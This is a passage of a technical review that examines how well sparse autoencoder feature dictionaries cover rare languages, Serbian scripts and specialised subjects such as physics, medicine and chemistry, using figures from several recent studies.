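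French makes up only a small part of Llama 3's training text and of the Pile, yet it scores as well as English. So a language can be rare in the dictionary's training text and still score well, as we would expect if it shares many directions with English. Finnish and Turkish also use the Latin alphabet, but they build long words out of many endings, so the tokenizer may split their words into more tokens. They also share less vocabulary with English. We can't separate these explanations using the table. We also can't use it to estimate how far scores would fall for a low-resource language like Yoruba, because none of the nine languages is low-resource in that way.

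*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, trained separate SAEs for each language on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,000 examples of a task. English text therefore can't have crowded out the Chinese features, and Chinese is hardly a low-resource language for Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yet on one task the mean squared error was 0.136 for English and 0.798 for Chinese, nearly six times as high. Explained variance, which measures the same reconstruction, gave a very different picture, with scores of 0.9996 for English and 0.9965 for Chinese that most readers would regard as equally good. Both scores probably owe a lot to the setting, as each SAE had more than 100,000 features and saw only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of very similar text.

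### The large open dictionaries

Most researchers download a suite of pretrained dictionaries, such as Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen-Scope for Alibaba's models. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, compared three of these suites on translation prompts in languages that include Kashmiri, Khmer, Ukrainian and Norwegian Nynorsk. They measured fidelity as one minus the relative error, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. The table's last column squares the relative error to make it more comparable with explained variance, though it doesn't subtract the mean.

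| Suite | Model | Features | Fidelity | Error as share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 0.90–0.96 | about 0.2–1% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 9B | 65,536 | 0.45–0.73 | about 7–30% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 0.26–0.55 | about 20–55% |

The ranges cover different layers, and Qian and Scherrer pooled the languages, so the figures can't show whether Kashmiri does worse than German. They do show that the choice of suite can make a very large difference on multilingual prompts. Part of that difference comes from the Gemma dictionary using 100 to 150 features at a time, while the other two used only 50. The figures also cover only the last token of each prompt, the colon after the name of the target language, and a dictionary might do much better or worse on ordinary words.

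Gemma Scope 2 reconstructs activations with high fidelity, but its features weren't always useful. At layers 15 and 16 of Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer could switch the output into English in 76–97% of cases by copying over a single activation from another prompt. They then tried to do the same with features, after checking by hand that the features matched the languages, but the share of English output stayed at its normal 0–5%. The 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt at these layers, compared with 80% at layer 13. A dictionary can thus reconstruct an activation almost perfectly but leave out the part that decides the output language, or scatter it over many features.

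### Weaker activations in Gemma 2

Another way to compare languages is to ask how strongly features fire on translations of the same phrase. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have 16,384 features at each of 26 layers. They collected English phrases that activate each feature to at least 80% of its maximum and translated them by machine into nine languages. They counted Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian as high-resource and Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam as medium- to low-resource. For each layer they calculated

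$$\Delta A = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the mean activation for each group. The gap was largest at layer 6, where the medium- and low-resource languages had 26.27% lower activations, and was still 19.89% at layer 25.

The difference is consistent, but any of the three causes could produce it. The model is weak in some of these languages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it answered 53.67% correctly in English but only 26.34% in Malayalam and 26.16% in Marathi, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the model captures little of a Malayalam phrase's meaning, even a working feature should fire weakly on it. Heavy splitting of Malayalam words could also lower the averages, as could a dictionary whose features match Malayalam badly.

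Sin and colleagues introduced a bias by choosing phrases that activate a feature strongly in English. Because of regression to the mean, even a perfect translation should score lower on average. Comparing two groups of translations removes part of this bias, except to the extent that the high-resource average includes English. Differences in translation quality also remain, since machine translation is usually worse for Malayalam than for Spanish, and a phrase that has lost its meaning should not activate the feature. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected the results.

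They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the model. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and a loss that pulls the activations for each language towards the English ones while keeping the English ones where they were:

$$|u_l - v_l| + \alpha\,\|u_l - u_{\text{orig},l}\|^2$$

Here $u_l$ is the English activation at layer $l$, $v_l$ the activation for the other language, and $u_{\text{orig},l}$ the English activation before fine-tuning. At layer 20, activations rose by 93.87% for Marathi, 87.69% for Malayalam and 86.32% for Hindi, while English activations kept about 91% of their original strength. Accuracy on the Malayalam science questions rose by 1.44 percentage points.

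The experiment shows that the existing features can fire more strongly on Malayalam once the model represents Malayalam more like English. This increase is expected because the loss rewards it. The small gain in accuracy suggests that weak feature activity was not the main limit on the model's performance.

The dictionary stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether it was missing any Malayalam features. For example, the original model might have had a good direction for drought in Malayalam, separate from the English one, that Gemma Scope lacked. Fine-tuning would then push the model to use the English direction, and the measured gap would shrink even though the dictionary still missed the original model's Malayalam direction. Testing the dictionary would require keeping the model fixed and retraining the dictionary on different text.

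### English-only and multilingual dictionaries compared

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment in *Multilingual Steering by Design*. They trained two sets of SAEs for LLaMA-3.1-8B and two for Gemma-2-9B. The sets had the same architecture, width and training settings. For each model, they prepared 2.1 billion tokens of English Wikipedia for one set and the same amount of Wikipedia text, split equally among 21 languages, for the other. Most of the 21 are large languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, but they also include Maltese, Tibetan and Afrikaans.

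This mix is much broader than the text often called multilingual. For example, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), EleutherAI trained a set of SAEs on a sample of RedPajama-v2, which is mainly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

The training runs used only a small part of the prepared text. Each run took 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, about 123 million in total. In the multilingual set, that is about 5.9 million tokens per language. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear nearly 600 times in the Maltese text, which may be enough to learn a feature, but a term that occurs once in a million would appear only about six times.

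Al Ghussin and colleagues tested which dictionaries are better for steering a model into a chosen language. They averaged the feature activations over text in that language, subtracted the average over all the other languages, and added the difference to the model's feature activations during generation. In the main test, the prompt asked for a translation from English into one language, such as German, while the researchers tried to steer the model to answer in another, such as Arabic.

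The next table gives the results at the layers that the researchers' selection rule picks. *Right language* is the percentage of outputs in the intended language. SpBLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and COMET uses a trained model to estimate whether the meaning is correct. Each cell gives the result for the English-only dictionary first and the multilingual one second.

| Model and layer | Right language | SpBLEU | COMET |
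|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 52.2 / 54.4 | 24.9 / 24.8 | 73.2 / 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 23 | 21.7 / 24.3 | 18.9 / 19.7 | 55.3 / 58.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 62.1 / 58.2 | 12.2 / 16.1 | 60.4 / 66.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 60.9 / 57.0 | 21.0 / 22.5 | 71.6 / 73.3 |

In Al Ghussin and colleagues' tests, multilingual dictionaries mostly gave better translation quality than English-only ones, by anything from almost nothing to about six COMET points. But on LLaMA they produced the right language less often at four of the five layers tested. At layer 25, where neither kind of dictionary could control the language, the English-only one scored far higher on translation (31.9 COMET against 11.3). These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that multilingual dictionaries consistently do better on both language and quality.

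A second task, summarising 108 English articles in another language, gave similarly mixed results. On Gemma at layer 14, the multilingual dictionary raised the share of summaries in the right language from 42.9% to 48.3%. On LLaMA at layer 15, it lowered the share from 44.5% to 30.5%, though the summaries were somewhat closer in meaning to the reference summaries.

A dictionary trained only on English can steer a model into Arabic because steering requires much less than coverage. The method needs a direction along which Arabic and other text differ on average, and a combination of English-trained features can approximate one. It doesn't need features for particular concepts in Arabic, such as drought. A dictionary could therefore be excellent for steering and still lack most of what the model knows about Arabic institutions or grammar.

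The procedure also protects the output from bad reconstructions. After changing the features, the researchers add back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so those parts of an Arabic activation stay in the model. Better steering is therefore only indirect evidence of better coverage. The researchers argue that English-only SAEs represent rarer languages weakly or lose their features entirely. This is plausible, but they give no reconstruction figures by language to test it.

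The comparison with the public suites better shows how much the language mix matters. On Gemma at layer 14, Gemma Scope reached a COMET of 61.8, about 11 points below Al Ghussin and colleagues' English-only dictionary. Training on 21 languages instead of English added 0.4 points. On LLaMA at layer 15, Llama Scope scored 2.7, compared with 71.6 for the English-only dictionary. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute Llama Scope's failure to its English-skewed training text and its design. The English-skewed text can't explain the failure by itself if a dictionary trained only on English works nearly as well as the multilingual one.

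Part of the difference could come from the steering method. The group used one fixed steering strength per model, which may suit the scale of some dictionaries better than others. At layer 6 of Gemma, for instance, steering with Gemma Scope produced the right language 74% of the time, while steering with either of the group's own dictionaries almost never did.

Other researchers, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), had success with Llama Scope in *LangFIR*. They looked for features that fire on all of 100 sentences in a language, and discarded those that also fire on random strings of tokens. In Llama Scope this left fewer than five features for each of the five languages they examined (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese). Removing a language's top two features made the model's predictions worse in that language and hardly affected the others, except that removing the English features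 made almost no difference even in English. Steering with such features gave the best average results of any method they tried, across twelve target languages and three models, including Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

Llama Scope therefore has features for at least some languages other than English, and the very low steering scores reflect how the other group used it as much as what it contains. However, all twelve of Wong and colleagues' target languages are fairly well resourced. Their method also finds features for each language as a whole, so it doesn't test whether the dictionary has features for particular concepts in that language.

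### What does multilingual training cost English?

A fixed-width dictionary that learns more features for Maltese has less room for English, but how much less is an open question. Al Ghussin and colleagues never steered into English, because it was always the source language, and they didn't measure how well either set of dictionaries reconstructs English text. They have released both sets, so measuring explained variance and L0 on English would be fairly easy.

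Anthropic's rule for Claude 3 Sonnet gives a rough estimate of how the training text affects coverage. Under that rule, a concept has an even chance of getting a feature if its frequency is about one divided by the number of live features. The group's LLaMA dictionaries have 32,768 features. If all of them are live and the rule carries over, a concept would need to occur about once in 33,000 English tokens to have an even chance of a feature in an English-only dictionary. English is one twenty-first of the multilingual dictionary's training text, so a concept that the model represents with an English-only direction would need to occur about once in 1,560 English tokens to have the same chance there.

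That loss is smaller than it sounds because it applies only to things the model represents separately in English, such as spelling patterns, idioms and perhaps some local institutions. It doesn't affect concepts that have one direction for all languages. Most features in Tiny Aya fire broadly, which suggests that many directions may be of this kind, at least in a model built for many languages.

The training text could also be split unequally. If half of it were English and the other 20 languages divided the rest equally, an English-only direction would need to occur about once in 16,000 English tokens, twice the frequency required in the English-only dictionary. A direction that the model uses only for Maltese would need to occur about once in 820 Maltese tokens, compared with once in 1,560 under equal shares. On these assumptions, this mix would preserve most of the English coverage and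 still give each of the other languages about half the text it gets from an equal split.

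## What happens on specialised subjects such as physics, medicine and law?

Specialised English text is a simpler test of a dictionary than text in a rare language. A physics paper has the same alphabet, grammar and function words as a news article, and the tokenizer splits most of it the same way, so tokenization is unlikely to be the main reason if a dictionary does worse on physics than on ordinary web text. Either the model represents physics poorly or the dictionary lacks features for it.

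### Gemma Scope on different kinds of text

Lieberum and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope SAEs on separate parts of the Pile and measured how much the loss increased on each. The SAEs did best on DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated exercises, and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The researchers suggest that the exercises are easy because they are formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. They tested neither explanation and give the results only as a chart.

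The mathematics result shows that unusual text isn't always hard to cover. Exercises such as "Solve 2x + 3 = 7" repeat a few patterns, so a small number of features can represent them. We should expect poor coverage mainly in subjects that need many features of their own.

The same team took SAEs trained on ordinary documents and ran them on conversations by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but they compared less well on explained variance. The team guesses that chat training adds some features that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, an SAE can lack these features and still increase the loss only slightly. For example, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an earlier finding that SAEs trained on pretraining text had no features for refusing a request,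 while SAEs trained on chats did.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's newer suite of dictionaries. It provides less information about specialised subjects because it evaluates the dictionaries on the kind of text used to train them and doesn't break the results down by subject.

### Specialized Sparse Autoencoders

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) proposes adapting a general SAE to one subject at a time. The method starts with a small sample of text on the subject, called the seed. For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens of research papers.

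This is far too little to train on, so the next step is to search a large corpus for similar text. They compared three ways of doing this:

- BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, and gives rare words more weight.
- Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each document into a vector, and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed's.
- TracIn looks for documents that would teach the SAE the same things as the seed. It scores a document $z$ against the seed $z'$ by the dot product of their loss gradients, $\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$. A high score means that a training step on $z$ would also lower the loss on the seed.

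They applied TracIn only after one of the other methods had cut the corpus to 1% of its size. Each method selected 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, about 1,500 times as much text as the seed. Finally, they fine-tuned the general SAE on the selected text. For physics, the SAE had 16,384 features and was built for the first-generation Gemma 2B, and the fine-tuning took 1,000 steps.

The general SAE was also trained on OpenWebText, so the selected text came from the same source but had a much higher share of physics. As a baseline, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the same SAE on OpenWebText without any selection. When they inserted the reconstructions into the model, it predicted physics papers better with every physics SAE than with the baseline at the same L0. Text selected with TracIn gave the best results, dense retrieval was slightly worse, and BM25 was worse still. The model, tokenizer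 and number of features were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the mix of training text affects coverage.

The SAEs were also tested on physics questions and instructions, which look quite different from papers. BM25 did much worse on these. Training repeatedly on the seed itself helped on papers but hurt on instructions, probably because the SAE had adapted to the format of papers as well as to physics.

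To check coverage of rare terms, the researchers listed the ten output tokens that each feature promotes most. They then calculated the share of tokens in physics papers that appeared on at least one list, treating common and rare tokens separately. The SAE trained with dense retrieval covered a clearly higher share of rare tokens than the baseline, and many of these were physics terms. The exact shares appear only in a chart. The measure is indirect, because a feature that promotes the token "boson" doesn't necessarily activate on text about bosons.

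### The tilted loss

Some terms are rare even in a physics corpus, and ordinary training gives them little weight for the reasons discussed earlier. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a *tilted* loss, which puts more weight on the examples that the SAE currently handles worst:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. The formula approaches the ordinary average loss as $t$ approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as $t$ grows. Each example's influence on the next training step is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$.

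Suppose a batch has two passages, one on a common topic with a loss of 1 and one on a rare topic with a loss of 3:

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the common passage | Weight of the rare passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

With a strong tilt, the SAE learns almost entirely from the example with the highest loss in each batch. In a small experiment on a model of children's stories, Muhamed and colleagues set the tilt $t$ to a billion. The errors on rare tokens became more even and the largest error fell, but the average error rose slightly.

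On physics papers, stronger tilts further increased the share of rare tokens with a feature, and the model's predictions stayed about as good at typical values of L0. The features were also easier to describe. A language model given a written description of a feature predicted whether it fires on a passage better for the tilted SAEs than for the baseline. Specialised SAEs trained with the ordinary loss showed no such improvement. The researchers attribute the improvement to the tilted features being broader, which they consider good for detecting a rare concept but worse for controlling it precisely.

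The drawback of a tilted loss is that it gives more weight to difficult text, which isn't always rare or useful. A corrupted web page could have the largest loss in its batch, and with a strong tilt it would then determine most of that training update. A tilted loss could also give more weight to the nonlinear errors that Engels and colleagues found, which may not correspond to any missing feature.

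### Removing gender from a job classifier

The best-known result for specialised SAEs is a 12.5-point gain on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, obtained with the ordinary loss. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender. The researchers then used SAE features to find and remove the gender information it relied on.

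The measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy across male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The original classifier scored 24.4%, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9%. To specialise the SAEs, the researchers used five biographies as the seed and retrieved 8 million tokens from the Pile. They also ran the test with the dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size, to ensure that many features were missing at the start.

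| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy after removing features | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, one eighth of the features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, one eighth of the features | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier shrinks the 12.5-point gain to half a point, so the general dictionary was nearly sufficient for this task. In the smaller dictionaries, the gain is still 31.4 points after retraining. Specialised training text therefore seems to matter most where a dictionary lacks many of the features it needs, as we would expect for a rare subject.

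These figures are a best case, because the researchers used balanced data to help choose which features to remove, and such data would often not exist in practice. Biographies of nurses and professors are also not a rare domain.

### Adding a second SAE for the errors of the first

Fine-tuning a whole dictionary may overwrite features that other text needs. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by freezing the general SAE and training a second, smaller one to predict its errors. If $\hat{h}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation $h$, the second SAE predicts

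$$\hat{e} = W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}) \approx h - \hat{h}$$

where $\sigma$ keeps only a few features active. The combined reconstruction is $\hat{h} + \hat{e}$. The second SAE has no constant term in its output, so it changes nothing when none of its features are active.

The researchers first trained a general SAE on layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, using educational web pages that are mostly in English. Then, for each of several kinds of text, they trained a second SAE with 1,024 features on a billion tokens. Each second SAE is allowed an average of five features per token, compared with 50 for the general SAE. The chemistry text comes from a project on conversations between AI agents, so much of it is probably machine-written. The closest test to law uses UN debates from the Pile of Law, a collection of legal and government documents, but these debates are very different from contracts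 or court judgments.

The table shows explained variance for the second SAE and two alternatives. One adds 1,024 features to the general SAE and trains only those, and the other fine-tunes the whole SAE.

| Method | Chemistry | UN debates | Russian web text | General web text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 0.571 | 0.693 | 0.455 | 0.719 |
| With a second SAE | 0.716 | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.717–0.719 |
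| With 1,024 added features | 0.726 | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.708–0.716 |
| Whole SAE fine-tuned | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.829 | 0.448–0.517 |

The general SAE left 43% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained on chemistry text, compared with 28% on general text. The second SAE closed almost all of that gap. Since the model and tokenizer stayed the same, the recovered variance must have been in the activations already, but the general SAE did not capture it.

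Results were similar with Llama Scope as the general dictionary. Explained variance rose from 0.551 to 0.702 on chemistry and from 0.668 to 0.756 on UN debates, with almost no change on general text.

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave by far the best results on the new text but ruined the dictionary for general use. Muhamed and colleagues also fine-tuned every feature, though for a much shorter time, so their specialised SAEs may have the same problem. Their test sets came from the target subject, so they don't measure how well the SAEs work on general text.

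Koriagin and colleagues found that training the second SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%. The loss became negligible after about 200 million tokens. Few narrow subjects have that much text, and many low-resource languages don't either. A researcher with less text could still use the second SAE on the target subject and switch it off for everything else.

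Some of the improvement could come simply from having more features, rather than from features for the new subject. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a sequence of SAEs trained on the Pile, each on the errors left by those before it. The sequence reconstructed activations better than one wide SAE with the same number of features, even though the subject matter did not change. A second SAE might therefore help on chemistry text even if it had not been trained on any.

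The extra active features probably explain little of it. On UN debates, five extra features raised explained variance by about 0.08, and allowing 50 instead of five added only another 0.024. Settling this would require a second SAE of the same size, trained on general text and tested on chemistry.

The new features suggest that some of the gain comes from real knowledge of the subject. One responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three most similar features in the general SAE were about numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. Another, for energy values in chemistry, was closer to existing features, as its nearest neighbour was a feature for chemical reaction terms. Koriagin and colleagues picked only five features for this comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 1,024 differ as much from the general SAE's features as the oxygen one does.

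### SAEs trained only on medical text

Another option is to train a dictionary on one subject from the start and give up on general coverage. An early example is *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), which used 38,427 clinical notes to train SAEs for a small medical language model. The reconstructions were close but not perfect. Because the model was medical, the results don't show how a general model's medical knowledge appears in a dictionary.

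O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of two general models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance at every level of L0 and did less damage to the model's predictions. It isn't clear whether the 15–20% is a relative increase or percentage points, and the underlying values appear only in charts. If Gemma Scope explained 0.70 of the variance, a 20% improvement could mean 0.84 (relative) or 0.90 (percentage points).

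Each Gemma Scope dictionary was trained on at least 4 billion tokens of text, over 80 times as much, but this evidently didn't make up for the smaller share of medical text.

The medical SAEs have features for infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and the use of the enzyme catalase to tell bacteria apart. The examples from Gemma Scope on the same text include features for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". These simple features are easy to describe, and their descriptions predict activity about as well as those of the medical features, so a dictionary can get a high interpretability score on medical text with few medical concepts.

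Even the medical dictionary has features that track spelling. One published example is a "lapse" feature that fires on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. These are different conditions, but they share a word and a general idea of something slipping out of place.

The researchers also split the remaining error into linear and nonlinear parts, using the method of Engels and colleagues. The medical SAEs left less linear error than Gemma Scope, as we would expect if they had learned features that Gemma Scope lacked, but they left more nonlinear error. The paper describes their nonlinear error as smaller, but they scored higher on this measure, and by the paper's own definition a higher score means that more of the activations' variance stays unexplained after the linear correction. Training on medical text therefore seems to have supplied missing features without reducing the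 nonlinear error.

About 94% of the examples come from one set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, all in the same format. This weakens the comparison because the medical SAEs could gain an advantage just by learning the format, while Gemma Scope had to cover every kind of web page. Training another SAE on exam questions about history or engineering and testing it on the medical ones would show how much the format contributes. O'Neill and colleagues also don't report how the medical SAEs do on general text. Given what full fine-tuning did to the Qwen dictionary, the SAEs would probably do badly.

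Poor results on a subject can also come from the encoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an encoder may pick a worse combination of features than a separate search for each activation would find. If such a search used Gemma Scope's existing features and reconstructed activations from medical text much better, those features would be adequate and the encoder would be causing the poor results. None of the studies of specialised text described here tested this.

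### How are rare subjects different from rare languages?

Koriagin and colleagues also trained second SAEs for seven languages, all using the same general SAE for Qwen. This allows an unusually direct comparison of subjects and languages:

| Text | Explained variance, general SAE | With a second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates (English) | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry (English) | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 |
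| German | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 |
| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 |

The dictionary explains English chemistry no better than Dutch, even though it was trained on far more English than Dutch. A dictionary can therefore cover a specialised subject as poorly as a foreign language. It explains UN debates nearly as well as general text, which suggests that Gemma Scope's poor results on Europarl come more from the languages in Europarl than from political speech.

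However, the gaps affect the model's predictions by very different amounts. Adding the second SAE lowered the prediction loss by 0.17 on chemistry and by 2.66 on Russian. One likely reason is that chemistry text is largely ordinary English. The general dictionary can represent its grammar and common words, and mostly misses the formulas and technical terms. In Russian, even words for "and" or "not" may lack good features, so the errors affect nearly every token. The chemistry text may also be easier to predict, which would leave less room for improvement.

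Llama Scope does much better on Russian, with an explained variance of 0.657 compared with 0.672 for general text. It does worse on chemistry than on Russian. A mostly English dictionary therefore doesn't have to score poorly on Russian, though we can't say whether the model or the training text explains the improvement, because both differ.

All seven languages reach 0.695 or more with only 1,024 new features. The general SAE may already have most of the concepts and lack only a limited set of features for each language. Alternatively, a few of the new features may fire on almost every token and correct a constant error, such as a missing direction for "this text is in Japanese". That would raise explained variance a lot without adding features for specific concepts such as drought.

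Finding more training text is also easier for a rare subject than for a low-resource language. A search of an ordinary English web corpus found 13.9 million tokens useful for physics, but the same search would find very little Yoruba. Someone building a feature dictionary for Yoruba would have to collect new text, and the available text might cover few specialised subjects.

Koriagin and colleagues add together the outputs of several second SAEs, each trained independently to correct a general SAE's errors on one kind of text. On chemistry, UN debates and Russian web text, the combination does almost as well as the matching SAE alone, but they tested each kind of text separately. Text that is rare in both language and subject, such as a chemistry textbook in Russian, would be an interesting test. Both the Russian and the chemistry SAE should be active on it, and where they correct the same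 error, their sum could overcorrect it.

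## Do features found mainly in English text recognise the same meaning in other languages?

Many do, but less reliably in rarer languages and scripts. To test whether a feature responds to meaning, we need to change how a text is written while keeping its meaning the same, because explained variance can't show whether it does.

Serbian is unusually good for testing this because a program can convert text between its Latin and Cyrillic scripts without losing anything, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. In the larger of two Serbian studies, Karne used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a newer version of the translation benchmark used for Tiny Aya. About a third each come from news, children's textbooks and travel guides. FLORES+ has professional translations of these sentences into Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, and a program produced the Serbian Latin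 version.

For each sentence, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, in all four forms. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest. This gave 3,600 texts.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, and used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 16,384 features at each layer. A feature counted as active on a text if it fired on the text's last token.

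### How many features do two versions of a sentence share?

The table gives the average Jaccard overlap across all layers. The last column converts it into a number of features, assuming each text activates 22, about the average at layer 31.

| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard overlap | Features in common, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | 0.73 | 19 |
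| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about 12 of 22 features, even though they have only their meaning in common. Unrelated sentences share about five, presumably because some features fire on almost any text. The additional seven are good evidence that the dictionary has features for meaning that work in both languages. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines.

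The ranking of the first three rows is limited evidence because the overlap for wording depends on how heavily the paraphrases were rewritten, and a professional translation from English into Serbian and Russian can't keep the wording completely fixed. Serbian and Russian are also related, so 0.50 may be higher than for a typical pair of languages.

The exact numbers also depend on the dictionary. With Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the Serbian scripts was 0.48, and a Gemma dictionary with 262,000 features also gave lower overlaps, though the overall pattern was similar in both.

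### How often do features miss the same meaning in Serbian?

Two texts can share most of their features even if a particular feature, such as one an auditor wants to monitor, is unreliable. Karne therefore tested features one at a time at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

Karne first looked for features that seem to respond to meaning. For each sentence, Karne selected the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, then looked up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. A language model sorted the labels, and Karne kept only features whose labels describe a subject or meaning, such as "airport". This removed a third of the labels, mostly ones about spelling, formatting or particular tokens.

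The next step was to check whether each feature also fired on other versions of the same sentence. For version $c$ at layer $\ell$, the miss rate is

$$MR_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{|P_\ell|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P_\ell} \mathbf{1}\left[\,i \notin F_\ell(s_c)\,\right]$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the set of qualifying pairs of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$, and $F_\ell(s_c)$ is the set of features active on version $c$ of that sentence. The bracket is 1 if the feature isn't active and 0 if it is. Layer 53 had 1,392 pairs. The feature was inactive on the English paraphrase in about 100 of them, on the Serbian Latin version in 360 and on the Serbian Cyrillic version in 480.

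| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16, the features work equally well in both Serbian scripts, within the margin of error. By layer 53, the miss rate is 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). In English, the same features' misses fall by half with depth.

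Even at layer 53, a feature fires on the Serbian Cyrillic version about 65% of the time. It fires on unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences only about 4% of the time, so most of the response to meaning carries over. But a user can't tell from the label "airport" that the feature is less reliable in Serbian.

The growth with depth may be partly because features at layer 16 are less selective than those at later layers. They fire on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, and a feature that fires on nearly everything seldom misses a sentence with its meaning. However, selectivity can't explain the change from layer 40 to layer 53, because the features are about equally selective at both layers (they don't fire on 95–96% of unrelated Russian sentences).

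### Are the labels wrong, or do the features fail?

Once a feature has qualified, its label does not affect the miss rate. If the label is wrong, a miss may not be evidence about the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58% of cases.

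A feature labelled "mice" fired on an English sentence about diabetic mice but not on its Serbian Cyrillic version, which is a clear failure. Another feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", fired on an English sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands but not on its Cyrillic version. That label fits even the English sentence poorly, so it doesn't explain why the feature fired there.

The sample is small, and Karne, the only judge, could see which script each miss came from. Still, perhaps two-fifths of the misses reflect both a label that is too narrow or wrong and a feature that behaves differently in Serbian. Changing the labels would not make the features fire, but labels written from examples in several languages might describe them better.

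### What else could produce a miss?

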